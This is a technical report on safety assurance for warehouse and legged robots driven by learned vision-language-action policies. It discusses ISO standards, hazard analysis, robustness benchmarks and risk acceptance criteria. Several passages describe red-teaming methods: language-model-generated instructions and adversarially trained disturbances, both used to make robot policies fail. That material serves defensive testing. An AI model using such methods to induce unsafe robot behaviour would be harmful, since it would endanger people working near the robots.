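Dropped loads are harder to address. If the arm loses its grip on an 8 kg carton 1.5 m above the floor, the carton lands after about 0.55 seconds at 5.4 m/s, with roughly 118 joules of energy, and cutting power to the motors does not affect the fall. An abrupt stop could cause the drop by jerking the carton out of the gripper. ISO's drafts list a fall caused by acceleration or deceleration as an example of a hazard, so a careful designer should consider this. The designer could choose a gripper that stays closed without power and have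 the safety controller prevent high lifts while anyone is near.

Neither measure helps if the policy stacks a carton badly and the stack topples ten minutes later, when the robot is in another aisle and there is no movement to stop. The risk depends on how well the policy stacks cartons, which is a performance limit in the SOTIF sense.

Moving slowly and gently may not be enough to make a robot with a sharp tool safe. A force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 0.01 newtons per square millimetre through a flat pad of ten square centimetres. The same force produces a thousand times that pressure if a blade touches the skin over one square millimetre. The robot therefore has to cover or retract the blade before anyone comes within reach. A safety controller can enforce this when the blade is a fixed tool with a switch that reports its position.

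A general-purpose gripper has no such switch. If someone leaves a box cutter on a carton, the policy might pick it up while clearing the pallet. The safety controller then receives the same joint angles and speeds as it would if the gripper held a roll of tape, so it works as designed but applies limits that suit the tape.

Some tasks require contact or near-contact. A robot may hand a carton to a worker, or hold up one end of a shelf while the worker bolts the other end to a wall. A rule that stops the robot whenever someone is within reach would make these tasks impossible. The safety layer can limit force and speed instead, but within those limits the policy still controls when the robot lets go of the carton and whether it nudges someone on a ladder. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a robot that loses power may drop the shelf. A legged robot that needs power to stay upright has this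 problem wherever it goes. ISO is drafting a separate standard for such "dynamically stable" industrial robots and lists it at the committee stage.

The conventional layer therefore works well for the robot's driving base and for an arm that people can stay away from. It works much less well where the danger comes from an object the robot handles, where people have to be close, or where stopping is unsafe. In those cases safety depends partly on the policy performing well, and the general machinery standards contain no method for showing that it does.

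### The first machinery standard for SOTIF

The ISO subcommittee for earth-moving machines, such as excavators and bulldozers, is drafting its own SOTIF standard, apparently the first for machinery. ISO/CD 6135 will set out general principles for design, verification, validation and work after the machine enters service. ISO's *Earth moving machinery* says the standard covers automation levels L1 to L5, including foreseeable misuse. The processes would also apply to existing systems adapted for a new operational design domain (ODD). The same provision would be useful in robotics, where an integrator may move a robot from a dry warehouse to a loading yard.

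The exclusions resemble those of ISO 21448. The draft leaves faults to the ISO 19014 series and does not cover cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of a feature, or eye damage from a laser sensor's beam. It also excludes display cameras and other visibility aids that do not affect the machine's motion.

The draft excludes machines that continue to learn outside the development phase. It would probably still cover most of the robots considered in this report, because a policy that developers train, test and then freeze does not learn on site. If the developers collect data from the fleet, retrain the model in their laboratory and send out an update, the learning arguably takes place in development. The draft would not cover a robot that adjusts its own model in the customer's warehouse.

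*Earth moving machinery*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the work to 14 March 2025 and assigns it to the working group on functional safety of control systems. According to ISO, the committee ballot opened on 19 May 2026, so the text is still some way from publication and could change. Its French title, in ISO's *Engins de terrassement*, refers to control systems with non-deterministic aspects, which arguably describes a learned policy better than the English "safety of the intended functionality". A companion working draft, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, proposes to verify such systems with methods from human-factors research, and ISO allows for the draft's use on other off-road machines.

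The project is evidence that specialists in one kind of machine found their existing standards insufficient. It is weaker evidence about robot arms, because an excavator driving around an outdoor site has more in common with a car than a robot packing boxes does, and the draft's general principles may not cover grippers.

ISO's robotics committee had no similar project in mid-2026. It was drafting a document on industrial mobile robots, and a group was preparing requirements for humanoid robot datasets, but none of its listed working groups was devoted to SOTIF or the safety of AI. A broader draft, ISO's *Robotics*, sets safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, as well as inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids.

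ISO 18497 covers automated agricultural machines, and in May 2026 voting closed on a proposal covering driverless machines that plough, weed and level soil. The proposal, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, is a conventional safety standard with a list of significant hazards. It excludes partly or fully self-evolving behaviour, even though mechanical weeding is an obvious use for cameras with trained vision models.

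The revision of ISO 12100 brings AI into the general standard. The third draft, described in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), covers the "principal implications" of machine learning for safety and is meant to provide generic measures. Its bibliography includes IEC TS 62998 and the ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, but not ISO 21448. The draft also adds a reference to self-evolving AI under hazard identification, which would remind a designer to consider a model that changes after delivery. The policy controlling the robot that hit the crouching worker never changed, so it is not clear that this reference would have helped.

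IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) lists two unresolved points: guards for moving transmission parts and the new concept of tolerable risk. The second draft failed at both the international and the European level, and according to the slides, France will also vote against the third if these points stay open. AI has not held up the revision, although Intertek (2025), a certification company, reported a debate over whether the standard should use the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

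### De Koning's research and the new European rules

The most systematic study of where machinery rules run out concerns heavy off-road machines. De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, summarises doctoral research at Tampere University in Finland. She identifies six areas in which manufacturers of highly automated machines have trouble showing compliance:

- failures while the machine is running
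- failures in its algorithms
- complicated system architectures
- intended behaviour that comes from data
- how well the parts are integrated
- the limits of formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a design is correct

Behaviour that comes from data is the closest to SOTIF, because training examples take the place of a written specification. Algorithm failures also overlap with SOTIF. Poor integration would include the mismatch between a model and its camera that Li and colleagues describe. The other three areas are less specific to learned policies. For example, complicated architectures and the limits of mathematical proof also affect conventional software. Adopting ISO 21448 would therefore address only part of her list.

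De Koning proposes a "safety reasoning module" that would sit above the ordinary safety functions. A light curtain always triggers the same response, whereas the module would assess risk from sensor data while the machine is running, using rules or AI, and choose which safety function to activate. It might slow the warehouse robot near a person on a ladder and stop it near a child. This would reduce needless stops, but if the module itself uses AI, someone has to show that its judgements are good enough. De Koning acknowledges that nobody has yet built the module or assessed its effectiveness.

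She also redefines controllability as the machine's ability to prevent harm by reacting in time, together with a supervisor's ability to intervene. She divides it into five levels based on how well the machine perceives the hazard and how well it can respond compared with human reaction times.

This suits machines without a driver better than the automotive definition does. It also shows how little a remote supervisor can help in the crouching-worker case. The robot detects no hazard, so it does not alert the supervisor, who may be responsible for many other robots and would need to be watching the right camera at the right second. De Koning says the method's effectiveness in safety design is still an open question.

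Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the new Machinery Regulation, will soon set legal requirements for supervision in Europe, and it counts software as part of a machine. According to de Koning, autonomous mobile machines will need control systems that can perform their safety functions independently, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. All 50 robots in the warehouse fleet would therefore need the supervisor's workstation and its network connection to run.

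ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard, has a narrower focus. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the Association for Advancing Automation, the trade group that announced the standard, emphasises that the new edition makes explicit the functional safety requirements that the old one implied. Meeting clearer requirements for the stop circuit does not show that a learned policy chooses safe movements. De Koning thinks the Machinery Regulation has made the manufacturer's task harder, because it is still unclear which standards a highly automated machine should follow, and how closely, to comply.

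## Conditions that make a learned robot policy act dangerously

Engineers have to find triggering conditions such as the crouching worker before an accident, when they are harder to identify. The car industry has several methods for doing this. In some, engineers start with the vehicle's surroundings and consider how these could affect it, while in others they start with a possible injury and trace its causes.

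### How engineers search for triggering conditions in vehicles

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts with the robot's surroundings in its analysis of emergency braking on SPIDER, a mobile test robot with a laser scanner at each corner. The software merges the scanners' readings into a map of nearby objects and brakes if one is closer than a calculated safe distance. The operational design domain (ODD) was a one-way road with dry asphalt, clear weather and a stationary object at the end. The researchers used a list in ISO 21448 as the starting point for a database that divides broad categories, such as weather, into particular conditions, such as heavy snow. They then added these conditions to the ODD one at a time.

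For each condition, the researchers asked which stage of the function it would affect: sensing, interpreting the sensor data, deciding or acting. Heavy snow shortens the scanners' range, so the robot may brake too late. Fog can look like an object, so the robot may brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain affects the acting stage because wheels grip less on wet asphalt. At 50 km/h, the researchers' formula gives a safe distance of about 40 metres, assuming the robot can decelerate at 5 m/s². If a wet road allowed only 3 m/s², the safe distance would be about 57 metres, and a robot that began braking at 40 metres would hit the object even if it had detected it correctly.

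The remedies depend on the stage. The researchers suggest adding radar for snow and assuming weaker braking in rain. They filled in their table by discussion rather than testing, so it contains only conditions somebody thought of.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction, starting from losses and hazards. Analysts write these down, then draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They check each command against guidewords, short prompts about how it could go wrong. The controller might not give the command, give it wrongly, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The analysts then look for causes of each unsafe command.

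*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to a single hazard of a driverless car, getting too close to a pedestrian. Starting from two dangerous behaviours, failing to stop and leaving the lane, the researchers identified 12 unsafe commands and 103 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 55 could involve a performance limit rather than a fault, and they were linked to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that dazzles the sensors. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios each, so a tester with little time would do well to start with those.

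STPA relies on the analyst to identify the hazards, so an analyst who forgets that a car can leave its lane will never look for the causes. Graubohm and colleagues also left open how to check that such an analysis is thorough and whether the method scales.

Robot makers can use STPA too. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analyses the controller of a mobile base that carries a heavy-duty arm. The base drives itself between tasks, stands still while an operator guides the arm by hand, and follows the operator's sideways steps during drilling. The same drive command is therefore correct in one mode and dangerous in another. Guidewords help analysts find this kind of problem. The researchers chose STPA partly because the standards for collaborative robots did not prescribe a particular method of analysis.

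Test and field data can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. Engineers search recordings for hard braking, near misses and moments when a person had to step in, then ask what these had in common. This works best with a large fleet.

### What changes with a learned policy

SPIDER's software has separate stages, so an engineer can ask which one a snowstorm would disrupt. A vision-language-action model (VLA) isn't divided this way. If a robot arm controlled by one goes to the wrong place, engineers can't easily tell whether the model failed to recognise a carton or recognised it and moved badly.

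STPA suits a learned policy better than a table of stages does, because it analyzes commands. An analyst can list "The policy closes the gripper while a hand is between its fingers" as an unsafe command regardless of what happens inside the model. The next step is harder, because the analyst must explain why the model would give that command, and this often requires experiments.

The policy's own movements also change its next input, so the robot can create its own triggering conditions. For example, the gripper may nudge a carton at the edge of the stack and turn it sideways. If the training data contains nothing like the resulting image, the next movement may be worse. Testers who vary only the starting scene can miss such conditions unless they also watch how each run develops.

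The user's instruction can also trigger a failure. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong et al., 2024) describes a model that obeys "Open the drawer" but fails when told "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", which a person would regard as the same request.

*10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that many VLAs ignore explicit depth information and that most have no sense of touch. A model without these inputs has to infer distance from ordinary images and can't feel a carton slipping.

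### A starting list for arms and legs

The first table applies these ideas to the warehouse robot's arm. Its entries are possibilities for a safety team to check.

| Condition | How the policy may go wrong | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent object, such as a glass bottle | The image mostly shows what is behind the object | The gripper knocks over or breaks the glass |
| Deformable object, such as a half-full sack | The object changes shape after the grasp | The load slips out or swings into someone |
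| Hidden mass, such as a carton of metal parts | The carton looks the same as a light one | The arm drops the load |
| Clutter | The policy picks the wrong object, or the arm catches a neighbouring one | Something falls off the stack |
| A hand entering the grasp | The training data contains few hands | The gripper closes on fingers |
| Shifted camera | A position in the image corresponds to a different place | The arm reaches into space where someone is working |
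| Reworded instruction | The wording is unfamiliar, or has little influence on the model | The arm does a task that nobody nearby expects |

The second table covers a legged robot working in the same building.

| Condition | How the policy may go wrong | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low friction, such as a wet floor | The policy takes its usual step and the foot slides | The robot falls against someone |
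| Soft ground, such as foam matting | The foot sinks and meets resistance late | The robot stumbles |
| Unexpected payload | The extra weight moves the centre of mass | The robot lurches sideways to recover |
| Push | The force or its direction is outside the training range | The robot falls or steps on someone's foot |
| Stairs seen from above | The steps look like continuous floor | The robot walks off the top step |

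A shifted camera could injure someone. Suppose an integrator installs the warehouse robot at a second site and mounts the camera 5 degrees away from its angle in the training data, which the manual allows. Nothing is broken and the image is sharp, but at a distance of two metres, 5 degrees corresponds to about 17 cm, so the arm reaches well to one side of the carton. If a worker is steadying the stack at that spot, the gripper closes on the worker's hand. Where people and the robot stack cartons together, only the limits on speed and force would protect the hand.

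A fall down the stairs could cause a worse injury than the dropped carton in the earlier example. Suppose a 30 kg legged robot is walking along a raised storage level towards a staircase. From above, the vertical faces of the steps are out of view and the grey treads blend into the grey floor, so the policy commands a normal step where there is no floor. A two-metre fall releases about 590 joules, five times the energy of the dropped carton, and the robot may hit someone coming up the stairs. The site therefore needs a gate or a reliable map that keeps the robot away from the edge.

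### What happens when researchers change the scene

Researchers can test many of these conditions by changing something in a task that a policy normally completes and counting how often it still succeeds. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, released between 2022 and 2024, on 18,604 generated scenes in simulation. Even under ordinary conditions, the best model succeeded in only 34.4% of the tests that involved picking up an object. Adding clutter reduced the models' average success at picking from 17.3% with no extra objects to 8.3% with four.

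The researchers then repeated each of the 1,434 successful runs three times with different lighting and three times with a slightly moved camera. About 61% still succeeded with the new lighting, but only 34% with the moved camera.

Newer models do far better on ordinary tasks, but many remain sensitive to the camera's position. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,030 variants of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Each variant changes one of seven factors. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, completed 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 56.4% when the camera was in a different position and to 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose, but was still 93.3% against a new background.

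One explanation, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), is that moving the camera or the arm changes the relationship between the image and the correct movement. A model that expresses movements in fixed room coordinates may then need very different numbers for the same intended action. The paper's model, MCF-Proto, uses coordinates that depend on the current scene, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

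Two papers from October 2026 show uneven progress. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the variants without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that handles a changed starting pose very well but rearranged objects badly. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Moved camera | New starting pose | Rearranged objects | Reworded instruction | New lighting |
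|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 69.7 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 98.3 |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 86.8 |

*ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8%, which is higher than these figures would allow with the benchmark's usual mix of tasks, so it may not be comparable with other models' totals. The separate scores for each kind of change matter more to a safety engineer, because an average over all seven is a poor guide to how a policy will perform at a site where the camera is at a new angle.

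Developers can fix some of these weaknesses once they know about them. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. The model's success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

They also tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Success rates were consistently lower than the separate effects would predict. A team that adds conditions to the ODD one at a time, as the SPIDER researchers did in their first round, may therefore underestimate how often the robot fails when the camera is slightly misaligned and the arm also starts from an unusual position.

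### Models that ignore the instruction

Karnik and colleagues looked for difficult wordings by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task description, and asked it for instructions that a user might plausibly give. The OpenVLA model picked up a drinks can in 76% of trials with the standard instruction but in only 30.8% with the generated ones. Fei and colleagues found a similar drop for the same model on different tasks, from 76.5% to 23.0%. Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which wordings failed, so a manual could not just list phrases for workers to avoid.

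More recent models lose much less performance when the wording of an instruction changes, but Fei and colleagues found that this is partly because some of them can determine the movement from the scene alone. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its performance on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

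A policy that does its usual task regardless of the instruction could be dangerous in a warehouse because it would seem reliable until somebody asked for something unusual. If a worker says "leave that one, I'm still taping it", the robot might grasp the item anyway. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) doesn't fall when testers reword the instruction, but it drops from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. The rewording score alone cannot show that a model follows instructions. Testers also need to change what they ask for while keeping the scene the same.

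### Tests on real arms and simulated legs

Simulations leave out much of the real world, but tests on real robots take a long time. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from edited photographs and then checked the predictions on a real arm. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations, and both succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. They then ran more than 500 trials under 12 altered conditions, with at least 20 per policy in each condition.

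Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, even though its training data included objects in many positions. A person standing close to the table made surprisingly little difference.

The prediction method uses an image generator to edit ordinary photographs, for example by adding a person or making the lighting blue. A second program uses the policy's internal representation to measure how far each edited image is from the training images. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images that are too far from the training images. The success rates implied by these predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to show that a robot is safe.

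The predictions also helped improve the policy. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. After retraining, success under those conditions was two to seven times higher.

Random testing can give false confidence in walking robots. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes a simulated four-legged robot whose learned controller receives no camera images. Four kinds of test produced no failures in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second model, an adversary, to find disturbances that would make the controller fail, and it succeeded every time. In a related experiment, they retrained a controller to withstand the pushes an adversary had found, but a new adversary found another weakness using sideways forces that the first had not used.

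A thousand random trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, provided that real disturbances resemble the random ones. Adversarial tests show that some combinations of disturbances make the robot fail, but not how often it would meet them. A warehouse worker who stumbles against the robot doesn't choose the push most likely to make it fail. Engineers still need the adversarial results to check whether a trolley or a slipping load could produce the same push.

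### When a failed task is dangerous

Nearly all these experiments count completed tasks rather than injuries or near misses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, criticise researchers who treat every malfunction as a safety problem. A robot that stalls or fails to pick up a carton may have harmed nobody. They propose three tests, drawing on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people:

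- whether the arm keeps a minimum distance from people while it holds a dangerous tool
- whether the arm and the objects it moves stay below speed limits
- whether the robot touches anything it must not touch

These tests are closer to what a SOTIF analysis needs, although the rule about contact covers damage to objects as well as injury to people. They also apply when the robot completes its task. In the experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, a person near the table hardly affected the success rate. That is robust task performance, but a safety engineer would also want to know whether the arm slowed down or kept its distance, because a policy that grasps just as well with someone in the way may not be responding to that person.

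Karnik and colleagues treated an object falling off the table as unsafe, and observed that a model could cause this even when the instruction was harmless, such as a request to rotate a block slightly and keep it in place. A filter that blocks dangerous instructions would not have prevented these falls.

A robot maker could get more safety information from existing benchmarks by recording speed, contact force, dropped objects and distance from people in every run. A policy that fails in 40% of runs, always by freezing the arm, may be less dangerous than one that fails in 2% of runs by swinging the arm across the aisle.

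### Whether the list can ever be complete

The list of dangerous conditions has no end, because people can ask a VLA for almost anything, whereas a car has one main task. Even the seven conditions in the arm table give 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Testing each single condition, pair and triple 20 times would take 1,260 trials for one task and one version of the model. Poria and colleagues add that current evaluations still omit reflections, lens flare, and water or dust on the camera. A good score for lighting therefore does not show how a policy will behave when low sun shines straight into the lens.

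Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) makes the search for dangerous conditions much smaller. A warehouse operator could limit the robot to ten tasks, let workers choose them from a screen, and have the robot check its camera angle against a fixed marker before each shift. The robot would lose some of the flexibility that made a vision-language-action (VLA) model attractive, and conditions such as a hand entering the grasp could still arise within a permitted task.

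A second reply is to automate the search for hazards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, argue that traditional hazard analysis cannot cover open-ended instructions because it depends on a finite list of functions. Their system starts from a short scenario, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. It picks out the important elements and looks up their physical properties in expert-written rules, for example that a child moves suddenly and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm.

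In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The system then uses the hazard, the relevant standards and the robot's capabilities to draft a safety requirement, which here limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot. But gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance. From 1.5 m/s, a robot braking at 3 m/s² needs about 38 cm to stop, while one braking at 1 m/s² needs over a metre. The robot would therefore have to detect the child sooner or drive more slowly.

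ARGOS expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. A separate language model gave ARGOS 8.21 out of ten for finding rare risks, and gave 6.73 to the language model ARGOS uses when it ran without the extra steps. Three human reviewers who rated a sample of 108 scenarios also preferred ARGOS, but by a smaller margin (7.26 to 6.43), and their ratings varied widely. They also found that the language model tended to repeat itself when prompted to reason step by step, listing a slipping risk six times in one scenario.

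These ratings measure how plausible and useful the hazards seem, not what share of the real hazards ARGOS found. The expert rules also limit which properties it can cover. ARGOS does not test the policy, so it could not show that a particular model fails when the table is a few centimetres higher. Chen and colleagues present it as an assistant for human experts, which seems right. A safety team could use it to suggest scenarios and then run perturbation tests on the most serious ones.

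The remaining option is to accept that the list is incomplete and have the robot detect unfamiliar inputs while it works. Majumdar and colleagues used their measure of unfamiliarity only before deployment, but the same calculation could run on live images and stop the arm when the result is too high. The threshold would need to be higher than theirs, which flagged about 35% of ordinary images to match the policy's ordinary failure rate. A robot that stopped that often would be useless. With a higher threshold, the robot would make fewer needless stops but miss more real problems.

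Such a detector may also miss what the policy misses. If the model responds to an aisle with a crouching worker almost as it does to an empty one, its internal representations of the two images may be nearly the same, and the detector would raise no alarm. No camera can detect hidden mass, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. For that entry in the table, a force sensor in the robot's wrist would be more useful, because it could register the extra weight in the first few millimetres of the lift, while the arm can still put the carton back down.

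## How safe is safe enough without a human driver to compare with

Nobody can list every condition that makes a learned policy act dangerously, so some risk remains when a robot starts work, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Car makers can start from how many people human drivers injure, but robot makers have no comparable figure for most of the work their machines do.

### The limit and the evidence for meeting it

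ISO 21448 treats this as two decisions. An acceptance criterion is the condition that residual risk must meet. A validation target is the amount and result of testing that would show that the product meets it. For the warehouse robot, the acceptance criterion might be at most one injury needing medical treatment per million operating hours, and the validation target a statistically derived number of hours without such an injury. A company that finds the testing too expensive should look for better evidence rather than relax the criterion, because the criterion depends on what risk people should have to accept.

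ISO defines unreasonable risk as unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so engineers cannot calculate the limit from the design alone. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) treats "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number. A criterion can also be qualitative. In ISO's example, the developers of a lane-keeping system that sometimes nudges a car off its line could compare the nudge with a gust of wind, which drivers already cope with. A robot maker could compare a light touch from the robot's arm with a colleague brushing past in a narrow aisle.

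Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 defines the acceptance criterion in terms of harm but also applies it to hazardous behaviour, which is usually more frequent. If one in 50 dangerous arm movements injures someone, a limit of one injury per million hours corresponds to one dangerous movement per 20,000 hours. Testers can check the limit on dangerous movements much sooner. However, the one-in-50 ratio would come from a particular warehouse and could be badly wrong for a busier warehouse.

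### Four principles for setting a limit

ISO 21448 offers four principles for choosing an acceptance criterion, and a company may use others. Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues (2021) describe three of the four for driverless machines in ports, taking them from railway standards, in *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery*.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** began as a legal duty in British workplaces. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra scanner on each of the 50 warehouse robots would prevent one serious accident over the fleet's life. Tiusanen and colleagues quote the British safety regulator's 2003 figures of £20,500 for preventing a serious accident and about £1.34 million for preventing a death. If the company treats a cost of more than three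 times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it should spend up to £61,500 on the scanners, or £1,230 per robot.

This calculation does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and companies are not allowed to use it to justify an intolerable risk. Following established good practice is often sufficient to satisfy ALARP, but there is hardly any established practice for learned policies.

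**At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB)**, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires the total risk of a new system to be no higher than that of a similar system that people already accept. The warehouse robot's nearest predecessor is probably an automated guided vehicle on a fixed route. That would be a fair comparison for the driving base, but not for the risks from a swinging arm or from cartons lifted above people's feet, which the older vehicle did not pose.

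**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** sets an absolute limit on risk, so it doesn't require a comparable machine. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which is that of children aged 5 to 15 in industrial countries. The railway standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. The standard assumes that up to 20 technical systems endanger a person at once, so each may add at most 5% of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. It counts one death as 10 major or 100 minor injuries.

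Suppose 100 people work among the 50 robots. MEM would allow the fleet one death in 1,000 years, or one per 200 million robot hours. If the robots caused only minor injuries, it would allow one injury every ten years, or one per two million robot hours. MEM limits the risk to each person, so doubling the number of robots around the same 100 people would halve the allowance per robot hour.

**Positive risk balance** requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm than human drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) expresses this as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. The principle is prominent largely because a German government ethics commission recommended it in 2017.

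Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative to these four, a proposal called "effectively no fleet incidents". For a fleet of 50 robots over ten years, that could mean no incidents in two million hours.

### How the human-driver baseline works

In ISO 21448's example for automatic emergency braking, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The new system must average at least that distance between instances of needless braking. This limit is cautious in one respect, because needless braking does not always cause a collision. Developers can also add a safety factor.

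Nolte and colleagues found that regulators also use human performance as the baseline, both in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and in the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving. Only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which matters because a car that avoids snow should not be judged safer just because it crashes less than people who drive in snow.

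The latest comparison comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo stands to gain from this result, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, found a similar one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that met this test per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

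The table gives the rates for crashes in which someone was hurt.

| Study | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The reductions almost match, but Waymo's human rate is two and a half times the other study's, partly because Waymo adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts injuries in its own cars' crashes more broadly. Each study tries to measure automated cars and human drivers in the same way, so many of the differences in method cancel out in the reduction. They don't cancel out for a robot maker who takes a single injury rate from published statistics.

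Robotaxis can be compared with human drivers because American states have recorded crashes and mileage for decades, federal rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes, and human drivers do the same job on the same streets. The comparison fails if any one of these is missing. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish little or no mileage.

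Even this baseline has limits. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It also states that a lower crash rate does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". Before each release, it argues in a safety case that they are. Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the stricter option of comparing automated cars only with unimpaired drivers.

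### What a robot could be compared with

The injury rate among workers doing the same job seems the closest equivalent to a human driver's record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports workplace injuries per 200,000 hours, which is what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The warehouse fleet also operates for 200,000 hours a year. In 2021 the rate for warehousing and storage was about 5.5 recordable injuries and illnesses, or 27.5 per million hours. A fleet that only matched this rate would injure five or six people a year.

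Much of that total comes from workers hurting themselves, for example by straining their backs. Robots don't suffer these injuries, so the useful comparison is how often someone moving cartons injures a colleague, and the headline rate does not separate out those cases. An hourly rate also favours slow robots. A robot that moves half as many cartons per hour as a person needs twice the hours for the same work, so people spend twice as long near it.

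**Forklift accident rates** cover heavy machines moving among people on foot. Around 2000, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that forklifts killed nearly 100 American workers a year and seriously injured another 20,000. Calculating an hourly rate also requires the total hours forklifts ran, which are missing. If there were a million forklifts, the rate would be 20 serious injuries per million hours if each ran for 1,000 hours a year, or 10 if each ran for 2,000.

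Forklift accidents also differ from robot accidents. Forklifts often kill their own drivers by overturning, which cannot happen with a robot that carries nobody. A forklift weighs several tonnes, so a much lighter robot should be safer than a forklift. The forklift baseline includes nothing like a robot arm reaching across a workbench.

Performance Levels (PLs) already specify failure rates that machine builders accept. The weaker end of PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, but that figure covers only the safety function and not the learned policy, so it is not a limit for the whole robot.

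In layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry that Tiusanen and colleagues suggest for autonomous machines, analysts multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails to stop it. If the policy swings the arm towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner misses one such case in 1,000, the arm reaches someone once per million hours. If a new policy does this ten times as often, the risk rises tenfold, even though the scanner's performance level is unchanged. The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, but a stack of cartons that hides a crouching worker from the policy's camera may also hide the worker from the scanner.

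**Pain and injury thresholds** are limits on a single contact. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work near people, permits up to 140 newtons when a robot presses on a hand and 65 newtons on the face. Its pressure limits draw on tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure on their skin became painful. (How a controller can keep a robot below these limits is a separate subject.)

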